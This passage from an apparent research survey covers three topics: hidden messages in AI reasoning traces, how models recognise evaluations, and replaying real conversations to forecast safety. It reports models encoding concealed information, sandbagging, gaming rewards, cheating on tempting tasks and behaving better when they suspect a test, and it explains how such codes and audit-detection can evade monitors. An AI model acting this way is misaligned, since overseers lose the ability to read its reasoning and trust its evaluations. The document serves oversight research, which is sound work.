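The two definitions also differ in what the sender must know. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* notes that Cachin's scheme relies on knowing the probabilities of innocent texts, while later schemes work without knowing the distribution in advance. Their senders still need a supply of innocent texts. Both definitions of security compare the suspicious texts with an innocent source, so they have no meaning until someone specifies that source.

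### Watermarks that only a key holder can see

A company that runs a language model knows its innocent source exactly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word. The company can add a hidden signal, or watermark, so that it can recognise the model's texts later. This is a harmless kind of steganography in which the only message is "this text came from our model".

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three procedures: one makes a secret key, one answers prompts with watermarked text, and one uses the key to check whether a text has the watermark. They require three properties:

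- Undetectability: no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage in telling the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send any prompts it likes and has a copy of the original for comparison.
- Soundness: the check flags any given text written without the key with only negligible probability.
- Completeness: the check recognises a watermarked text, except with negligible probability, if the text has enough entropy.

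Ordinary detectors of AI text have no guarantee like soundness, but a watermark can identify only texts from models whose owners added one.

The entropy in the third property is the empirical entropy of a particular answer x to a prompt:

H(x) = −log₂ Pr(the original model answers with x)

An answer that the model always gives has 0 bits of entropy, and one that it gives once in 1,024 attempts has 10 bits. No undetectable and sound scheme can reliably mark answers with so little entropy. Soundness means that, under almost every key, the check doesn't flag the 10-bit answer. To produce only text that the check flags, the watermarked model would have to stop giving that answer. A user who sent the same prompt 10,000 times would then see the answer about ten times from the original model and almost certainly never from the watermarked one.

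Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) proved in the conference version of their paper that a scheme with all three properties is possible for any language model if one-way functions exist. The scheme recognises texts of length L whose entropy is at least a fixed multiple of λ√L, where λ is the security parameter. Entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, so any ordinary text meets this threshold once it is long enough. Taking the fixed multiple as 1 for illustration, a text with one bit of entropy per word would need 128² = 16,384 words when λ = 128.

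Anyone who has the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, so publishing the key ends undetectability. Publishing it doesn't make the text worse, unless the measure of quality depends on the key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) uses the same reasoning to show that an undetectable watermark can't lower any measure of quality that an efficient program can compute without the key, because a lower score would reveal the watermark. An imitation can therefore satisfy every efficient judge who doesn't have the key and still lack the watermark, which is one difficulty for training by imitation.

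Some other watermarks are invisible in one answer but not in many. Christ and Gunn describe schemes in which each answer has exactly the right distribution, but all answers depend on the same secret random numbers. A user who compares many answers may notice, for example, that they favour the same first words. The source that repeats one secret string has the same weakness.

People also edit texts, and a watermark that survives scattered edits needs more structure, which can help an observer find it. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a distinguisher can detect every earlier scheme of this type in about n^(log n) steps, where n is the length of the code behind the watermark. That is more than polynomial, so the schemes still meet the definition, and at n = 1,024 it is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is out of reach. But the most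 robust version of one image watermark uses settings that let an attacker find the key in about n³ steps, which is only a trillion for n = 10,000.

Their own scheme seems to resist such attacks, though its security depends on a new conjecture. The share of edits it is guaranteed to survive shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token (a word or part of a word), so halving the entropy divides that share by about 128. This matters because realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) lists this scheme among those that need more entropy per token as the vocabulary grows. It presents a scheme that needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, but that scheme protects only against random changes.

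### An AI system's reasoning has no innocent version

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers and other AI systems read this reasoning trace for signs of bad intentions or forbidden shortcuts. The check would fail if a model could put useful information into the trace that only the model itself could read, making it both the sender (Alice) and the receiver (Bob) of a hidden message.

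Anwar and colleagues explain that neither classical definition can be applied here, because nobody has a source of innocent traces. To collect them, a researcher would already have to know which traces contain no hidden content, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Traces from another model are a poor substitute, since normal reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training. A trace from OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, contains strange word choices that could be an attempt at a code or a harmless habit.

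Researchers often ask another language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss hidden content that looks normal, and it can flag odd but meaningless phrases that training left behind.

### Information that a reader can use

Anwar and colleagues therefore compare what different readers can do with a text, instead of comparing the text with innocent ones. They start from a measure of usable information that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, called V-information. Let V be a class of predictors, Y the thing to predict, X what the predictors already know, and Z an additional signal. Each predictor d in V gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the class is

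H_V(Y | X) = min over d in V of E[ −log d[X](Y) ]

and H_V(Y | X, Z) is the same quantity when the predictors also see Z. The usable information in Z is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

Suppose Y is the result of a fair coin toss and Z is a French sentence that gives the result. For predictors that read only English, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit with or without Z, so Z's usable information is 0. For predictors that read French, Z's usable information is 1 bit. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller classes, processing a signal can add usable information, although it never adds Shannon information. Translating Z into English, for example, raises its usable information for English readers from 0 to 1 bit. Like epiplexity, V-information depends on the observer's abilities, but it measures how much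 a signal helps answer one particular question.

A more able class of predictors doesn't always gain more from a signal, because it may be able to answer the question without the signal. The measure is never negative as long as the predictors can ignore Z.

Many language models give an answer without reliable probabilities, and an overseer usually cares about how often an answer is right. Anwar and colleagues therefore allow any score u(y, c) for giving the answer c when the truth is y:

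I_V(Z → Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X, Z])] − max over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])]

If u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the gain in accuracy from seeing Z.

### The steganographic gap

The new measure needs two readers. The receiver is the system that may know the code. The trusted reader, which Anwar and colleagues call the sentinel, should be about as capable but not know the code. An auditor gives both the same question, with and without the text Z, and works out how much each of them gains. The steganographic gap is the difference:

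Δ = I_receiver(Z → Y) − I_trusted(Z → Y)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_trusted / I_receiver. It is 0 if both readers gain equally, 1 if only the receiver gains, and negative if the trusted reader gains more.

Cachin's setting is a special case. Suppose a text is equally likely to contain a hidden message or not, and the receiver can always tell which. The receiver's accuracy then rises from 1/2 to 1. A trusted reader with unlimited computing power can reach an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, a gain of TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV. If the scheme is ε-secure with ε = 0.02, the gap is at least 0.9.

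The gap can reveal even perfectly secure steganography, which no examination of the texts alone can detect. This is consistent with the definition of perfect security. The receiver's behaviour depends on the key, so an auditor who can watch the receiver respond has access that Eve lacked. The size of the gap depends on how much the hidden information helps the receiver answer the question, so one bit that decides the answer produces a large gap and a long but irrelevant message produces none.

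### Experiments with codewords and ciphers

Because current models showed only early signs of hidden reasoning, Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had introduced themselves. In one task, a small language model tracks a coin through a series of flips and outputs which side is up at the end. They trained one version to reason normally, one to use two codewords for the sides of the coin, and one to use four. Each version then served as the receiver of its own traces or as the trusted reader of another version's. The table shows gains in accuracy. Two of the trusted readers' gains are calculated from the published gaps.

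| Receiver | Trusted reader | Receiver's gain | Trusted reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

In the last two rows, the trusted reader has two unfamiliar codewords, but the gaps are very different, so the number of unfamiliar words doesn't predict how well a reader will do. When the receiver and the trusted reader were the same model, the gap was about zero.

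Giving the trusted reader more time to think reduced the gap. The longer the researchers made two ordinary models reason about traces with two codewords, the more often the models worked out what the codewords meant. Training a model to rewrite the traces so that both readers gained equally from them also reduced the gap, from 0.93 to 0.06. The rewritten traces raised the trusted reader's gain from 0.035 to 0.480 without reducing the receiver's. A rewriter trained only to keep the receiver's answers the same left the gap at 0.91.

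Another experiment showed how much the result depends on the auditor's question. The researchers took traces from school mathematics problems, added a sentence about being evaluated to half of them, and put the words, but not the numbers, into a simple cipher before showing them to the trusted reader. When asked for the answer to the problem, the receiver gained only 0.7 percentage points more than the trusted reader, because the numbers revealed the answer. An auditor who asked only this question would have found nothing hidden. When asked whether the trace mentioned an evaluation, the receiver gained 45 points and the trusted reader almost nothing.

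### When a reader fails for another reason

A positive gap shows that the text contains something the trusted reader didn't use, but not that anybody hid it. A weaker trusted reader may be unable to follow difficult but honest reasoning, which is a serious limitation when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several trusted readers, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. They also suggest using people as the fixed standard. The gap then measures useful information that people can't get from the text, whether or not a system hid it on purpose.

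Weak readers can also produce the opposite result. On uncoded mathematics traces, a small trusted reader's accuracy rose from 15% to 93%, while the larger receiver's rose from 32% to 91%. The small model gained more because it started from a lower accuracy, so the gap between the receiver's gain and the reader's was negative. Such a difference could hide a real code.

A trusted reader may miss a hidden message because it doesn't try to decode it. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a deliberate flaw, and readers of its reasoning had to identify the secret input that triggered the flaw. After 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with the ordinary GPT-4.1 as the trusted reader and 1.00 with GPT-5. But GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, perhaps because its safety training makes it avoid text in cipher. The receiver had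 also become worse at reading its own traces. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 rose from 0.65 to 1.00, but the difference in gains fell from 56 percentage points to 24. The normalised gap should therefore always be reported with the gains used to calculate it.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, show how unreliable a single reader can be. They had three language models hide given messages in 7,200 texts and then asked each model to recover the messages from its own texts. A separate program, which knew the messages, confirmed that 168 of the texts contained messages the models had missed. When all three models read the same 158 texts, one recovered 157 messages, another 19 and the third 1. Knowing what to look for explained part of the difference. On a different set of 72 texts, instructions for finding the hidden symbols raised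 the weakest model's score from 5 to 57.

A model's success at reading a hidden message can also be misleading. Tailor and colleagues took 58 texts that a model had read correctly and changed one letter of the hidden message in each. The model still gave the original message for 44 of them and gave the new one for only 4. It may have been guessing a likely word from part of the code.

### A code that everyone can read

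A text can carry information indirectly without hiding it from anyone. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, applicants of one nationality always got the loan and applicants of another never did. They penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a warmer tone for one group than for the other. The model reached about 90% accuracy, while a rule based on income and expenses would have reached only 70%, so the summaries evidently conveyed nationality.

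The trusted reader was the same model before this training. When asked to predict the decision from a summary, the receiver and the trusted reader were both right 88% of the time. The summary had raised the receiver's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the trusted reader's by about 22, so the normalised gap was −1. When they were asked for the applicant's nationality, the summary improved neither's accuracy. The gap is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, but the researchers report it as zero.

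By this definition the tone of the summaries is not steganography, because any capable reader can use it. The decisions still depended on nationality, even though neither model could name the nationality from the summary. A gap of zero or less therefore shows only that the trusted reader can use the text as well as the receiver can, not that the text is harmless or that an overseer has noticed what it conveys. In an earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues, which used a similar task, longer training moved the model from a public code to a private one, and the gap became positive.

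### Rewriting the reasoning and training again

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. The test looks for codes that a model may have learned during reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It works as follows:

1. Collect reasoning traces in which the trained model reached correct answers.
2. Have another language model paraphrase them, to remove any code while keeping the reasoning.
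3. Take two copies of the model from before the reinforcement learning, and train one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

Equal performance by the two copies is meant to show that the model's ability didn't depend on a code. But it could also occur because the code survived the paraphrasing and was available to both copies, or because the first copy failed to learn the code from a limited number of examples. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrases may have lost a code or part of the honest reasoning. Fabien Roger, who proposed the test at Anthropic, pointed out such difficulties himself.

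Anwar and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing works by training a model on six known codes for nationality in loan summaries. Two codes were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning, such as whether the summary presents the same facts favourably. Before paraphrasing, the model decoded all six with 100% accuracy. They then tried a mild paraphraser, adapted from Roger's, and a stronger one told to disrupt every possible code. The last column of the table gives the steganographic gap on the original summaries.

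| Location of the code | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | Accuracy after strong paraphrasing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% | 52 and 34 |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% | 28 and 27 |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% | 48 and 28 |

The mild version fully removed only one of the six codes. The stronger one damaged the four codes hidden in formatting and wording, but it also changed the content of about 16% of the summaries. In one summary, it turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold error. Neither version had much effect on the codes hidden in the meaning. A better paraphraser wouldn't help, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves any code hidden in it.

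The gap was positive for all six codes, but the largest value was too high because the trusted reader had trained on summaries in a different style and approved most of the unfamiliar ones. When it rewrote them in its own style before judging them, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the gap from 52 points to 35. The researchers also knew what the codes concealed and asked the matching question, which favours a larger gap. Codes that arise during reinforcement learning may be less regular and easier to remove by paraphrasing, and there are probably fewer ways to convey a message through the meaning of a mathematical proof than through that of a loan summary. The experiment shows that the paraphrase test can miss a code, but not how often.

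### What the gap needs in order to work

Anwar and colleagues name three conditions for using their method. First, the auditor must be able to capture the signal and show it separately to both readers, so that their responses can be compared. Second, the auditor must be able to see how the receiver responds without letting the response do harm. An auditor can run a model's answer to a coding problem on an isolated computer, but can't let someone transfer money to test whether a message would make them do it. Third, the effects must appear during the audit. If the receiver acts on the information only months later, the gap during the audit is zero.

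Reasoning traces usually meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to guarantee, because a message may be useful only when combined with a fact that the audit leaves out. Anwar and colleagues proved that the gap can then be exactly zero in the audit and positive in real use, even with unlimited data and the best possible readers. They also proved that for any finite list of audit questions, there can be a hidden message that helps with none of them but helps with another. Because the message must be irrelevant to every question on the list, adding questions can only reduce what stays hidden. An ordinary watermark is a harmless example. It identifies where a text came from but carries no information about its subject, so the gap is zero for any question about the content.

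The method also assumes that the receiver performs as well as it can during the audit. If a model detected the audit and deliberately did worse, it would appear to gain less from its own trace, and the gap would shrink. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than deliberately failing an ordinary test, because the model would have to match the performance of a trusted reader whose identity the auditor can keep secret.

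## Can an AI system tell a test from real use?

An audit for hidden messages works only if the model performs during the audit as it would elsewhere. Most safety tests depend on the same assumption. Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations, such as a trading firm where it could profit from inside information, and treat its behaviour there as evidence of what it will do for real users. This reverses the roles in the imitation game, because the evaluator produces the imitation and the AI system is the observer that may be able to tell it from real use.

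An AI system can know a lot about tests, since its training data may include benchmarks and discussions of how evaluators work. An agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, can also investigate its situation. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised that its questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

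### When test results carry over

If a system can't tell tests from real use with an advantage above ε, the rate of any behaviour differs between them by at most ε, because a larger difference would itself distinguish them with an advantage above ε. Test results can also carry over to real use when a system easily recognises tests but behaves the same in both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), calls this consistency evaluation invariance and its opposite evaluation sensitivity.

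A simple model shows how awareness and sensitivity combine. Suppose the system first decides whether it is in a test, and its behaviour then depends only on that verdict. Let t be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and f the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let b₁ be its rate of misbehaviour after the verdict "test", and b₀ its rate after the verdict "real". Then

(rate in real use) − (rate in tests) = (t − f) · (b₀ − b₁)

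The factor t − f is the advantage of the system's verdict, and b₀ − b₁ is the sensitivity of the system's behaviour to that verdict. For example, suppose a system recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 20% of real cases for tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of the others. Evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%, while the rate in real use is 8.2%. The gap of 6.3 percentage points would be zero if either factor were zero.

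*A Framework for Eval Awareness* sorts models in a similar way, by whether they recognise the evaluation and whether they behave in it as they would in deployment. It includes a case that the simple model leaves out, in which a model takes a test for real use but still acts differently in real use because the test represents the wrong job. For example, a realistic test may have a model design a company's security infrastructure when its actual cybersecurity job will be different. The model's behaviour then distinguishes the two situations, although the model never suspected a test. A small ε would rule this case out, but a model's failure to recognise tests does not, because "is this a test?" is only one of the distinguishers it could run.

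### From a ranking to an advantage

Researchers usually report evaluation awareness as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The system scores each transcript on how much it looks like a test. The AUROC is the probability that a random test gets a higher score than a random real case, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it depends only on how tests rank against real cases, it isn't affected by how readily the system suspects a test or by how many of the transcripts are tests.

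To relate the AUROC to the advantage, choose a threshold and call every transcript with a higher score a test. This gives a value of t and a value of f. The curve plots t against f for all possible thresholds, and the AUROC is the area below it. If a is the largest value of t − f at any threshold, the curve never rises above the line t = f + a. It therefore leaves out at least a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square, whose two short sides have length 1 − a. So

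AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − a)²/2, and therefore a ≥ 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUROC))

For an AUROC of 0.83, the square root is √0.34 ≈ 0.58, so the advantage is at least about 0.42. It would be 0.66 if the system gave only yes-or-no verdicts, because an advantage of a would then give an AUROC of (1 + a)/2. Under the rule about behaviour, a system with an advantage of 0.42 could still do something in 42% of real cases that it never does in tests. Whether it does so depends on its sensitivity.

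An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Suppose a system can recognise 1% of real cases with certainty and can't tell the other 99% from tests. Its AUROC is then 0.505, and it would take a very large experiment to distinguish that from chance. Yet the system could misbehave in that 1% of real cases and never in a test.

### How well models recognise tests

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models tell evaluations from real use in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which was which. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the signs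 of an evaluation included vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and an unusually formal tone. The models' judgements also correlated strongly with people's.

Li and colleagues built a newer collection of 746 transcripts, with 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, such as whether an interaction served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. For each model, they searched for the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the data. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answered with "test". Needham and colleagues had used a fixed set of questions, which lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The table converts the main results into advantages using the bound above.

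| Study | Model and material | AUROC | Advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues | Best model, all transcripts | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Needham and colleagues | Best model, agents only | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

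In the study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest AUROC among that company's models. Part of each score may come from the mix of transcripts, because chats made up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest came from agents. An observer that called every chat a test and everything else real use would have an advantage of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.60.

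Another problem is that researchers often take their real conversations from a mixture of AI models. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six. The scores, where higher means more test-like, depended on which model wrote the replies, even though every transcript came from real use. They averaged 0.41 for Claude Opus, 0.53 for the GPT models and 0.60 for the Gemini models, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation. A study that takes its real conversations from Claude will therefore make every judge look better at recognising tests than one that takes them from Gemini. The judges showed little favour towards their own company's models, so the effect seems to come from the style of the replies. Li and colleagues recommend comparing tests with real conversations from the same family of models as the judge.

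The wording of the question can matter even more. GPT-5.4 almost never marked transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind them, but it marked more than 89% of the same transcripts as tests when asked where they came from. It could evidently recognise the source while treating the task as real work, so a single "awareness" score does not show which of these judgements would affect its behaviour.

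Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly and can report every difference it reacts to. GPT-5's poor explanations of how it recognised human answers give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

### Internal signals and written remarks

Evaluators can also look for awareness without asking about it, because some models often mention tests in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions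 a case in which an outside evaluator refused to assess a leading model because its frequent remarks about evaluation made the results unreliable.

A model may recognise a test without writing about it, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They take pairs of prompts that differ in whether they point to a test or to real use, and average the difference in activations across the pairs. The result is a direction called a linear probe. A new prompt's score is the position of its activations along this direction.

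In July 2025 Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes to detect test-like prompts from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, one for each combination of 80 layers and six sets of training prompts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829. They chose the best layers using the same data they used to calculate this figure, which tends to inflate it. However, random directions reached only 0.517, and a classifier based on prompt length reached 0.584. They then applied a probe with an AUROC of 0.816 to four collections of prompts for testing deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one collection as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others.

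Heidari and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026 on six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine. They derived each direction from just 16 pairs of prompts telling the model that it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The direction then separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, an advantage of at least 0.22. This is interesting because the direction was learned from sentences about users and evaluators; any program that classifies texts by topic could also separate the two collections. In the two Olmo models, for which earlier training stages are available, the distinction existed before the models learned to hold conversations and grew clearer when they did.

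For every model, at least 93.9% of replies to the honesty questions contained no sign that the model was aware of the test, and at most 0.2% contained an explicit one. The probe's score didn't predict which replies would contain such signs. The correlation stayed below 0.19, about what random directions gave. Either the models recognise many tests without mentioning it, or the probe mostly measures something else, such as the style of the prompt. When Heidari and colleagues added the probe's direction to the models' activations, the models wrote more about evaluation, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction is therefore somewhat connected to awareness, but a low probe score or a reasoning trace that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed it.

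### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they expect a test, which would make evaluators too optimistic. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about experiments on scheming, describes editing a model's reasoning. Removing thoughts about evaluation made covert misbehaviour more frequent, and inserting them made it less frequent. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a similar result from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Suppressing one internal signal for evaluation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much less effect.

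Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may agree to harmful requests more readily when it sees no real consequences.

In the most direct comparison so far, models looked worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents decide what to do when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the evaluation's purpose.

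They then changed what the agents knew. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a substantial one. A false statement about what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate in the opposite direction. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning so that it can finish the job. Comparing tests with real use can't fully separate such effects from differences between the tasks, but the statements changed only what the agent was told. A model with two verdicts, "test" and "real", is evidently too simple for these agents, because their behaviour depends on what they think a test rewards.

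*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this with a different model and type of test. Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A simple count of remarks about evaluation would combine these two kinds of remark, although they go with opposite behaviour.

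The largest reported change comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who used the sentence would have measured a cheating rate for Fable 5.2 about a fifth as high as the rate without it.

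The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. peralice tested only one added sentence, chosen because it was the most informative change to the prompt in earlier work. The sentence also mentions what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the bare fact of a test makes no difference. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed scoring system. It seems sensitive only to tests that are obviously about behaviour, which are the ones safety evaluators use.

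### What the 43% figure measures

Anthropic publishes a number that seems to combine awareness and sensitivity. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examines the model's internal signals, and a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. As cheema reports, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

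According to cheema, the system card leaves unclear how common awareness of being tested was and gives almost no estimate of its effect. A score between 2 and 5 can mean weak evidence of awareness, or clear awareness with no visible effect on the model's choices, so the total share of transcripts with awareness may be well above 43%. The 43% figure also doesn't show whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or agreed to one because it thought nobody could get hurt.

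The figure also covers only tests. Calculating an advantage would require knowing how often the same investigator finds the same signal in real use. If Mythos 5.2 acted on a suspicion of testing in 43% of real conversations too, the suspicion would create no gap between tests and real use. If it never did so in real conversations, the gap could be as large as 43 percentage points for some behaviour. The rise from 32% to 43% is a warning about the trend, but it can't be used to calculate any error in Anthropic's safety results.

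Several attempts to change models' behaviour by altering their awareness of being tested have had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on purpose on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along their probes restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model that it was in real use restored 83%. Other internal features restored up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons restored almost as much. A good probe can therefore detect a difference that has little effect on the model's decisions. The two versions of Fable suggest that sensitivity also varies between models, so a test that finds no effect needs repeating for each new model.

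### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and some of the changes are easy. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. It reports that the models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task itself was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Deleting instructions about the model's own thinking from the prompt removed this awareness even in capable models.

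When an evaluator revises a test until a model no longer recognises it as a test, the evaluator acts as the generator in a GAN and the model acts as the discriminator. Unless the model is concealing that it recognised the test, success shows that this model, questioned in this way, can't find the remaining differences between the test and real use. The next model may find them, and evaluators usually have to design a test before they have the model that will take it. Even a test that every model mistakes for real use may represent the wrong job.

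Developers could weaken the observer instead of improving the imitation. In the LessWrong post *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing information about particular tests and oversight methods from the training data. This should help against clues that a model can understand only because it has read about them, but it would help less against clues that anyone can see, such as an implausible task. Cam is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful but bases this on intuition and conceptual arguments, as experiments are still in progress.

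Because advantage is the same in both directions, one can also make real use look more like a test. Brazilek and Ornament (2026) suggest this in *Plan B for Alignment* for a system that behaves well unless it is certain that it is in real use. Such a system could pass every test without recognising any of them. The risk depends on how many real cases look unlike any test, such as the 1% in the example with an AUROC of 0.505. The idea is untested. It would also have little effect on a system that responds to the supposed purpose of a test, and might make such a system behave worse, if Hsu and Arnesen's result applies in real use.

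### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a method in which the test is nearly identical to real use by construction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and delete everything after each chosen message.
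2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then count how often each kind occurs.
4. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

In a replayed conversation, the new model sees real requests from real users, so few signs of a test remain. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of traditional tests for evaluations. As a distinguisher, the model therefore has an advantage of 0.003 in telling replayed conversations from real ones, and about 0.95 in telling traditional tests from real conversations.

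Its verdict again comes from only one distinguisher. The earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from the old model, and the new model might detect that they differ from what it would have written. Li and colleagues found that such traces persist. After they deleted and regenerated the last nine messages of a conversation, the identity of the original writer still accounted for a similar share of the variation in scores. They studied judgements about tests, though, and the effect on behaviour may be small. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its predecessor's conversations instead of its own, no rate of misbehaviour changed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

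Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Of the 13 such cases involving disallowed content, the replays predicted 12 correctly, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4 overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well as the replays, since many of its rates had hardly changed.

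The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from the environment, which was simulated even though the conversations were real. A reply may depend on tools, such as a search engine or a file system, whose state has changed since the original conversation. Small differences in how the developers run the model also affect replies.

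This is a more serious problem for agents, because most of what an agent sees comes from its tools. Williams and colleagues report that simulating the tools with another model is a promising solution. Their main forecasts exclude programming agents, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts also cover only the next reply, so they miss anything that develops over a longer exchange with the new model.

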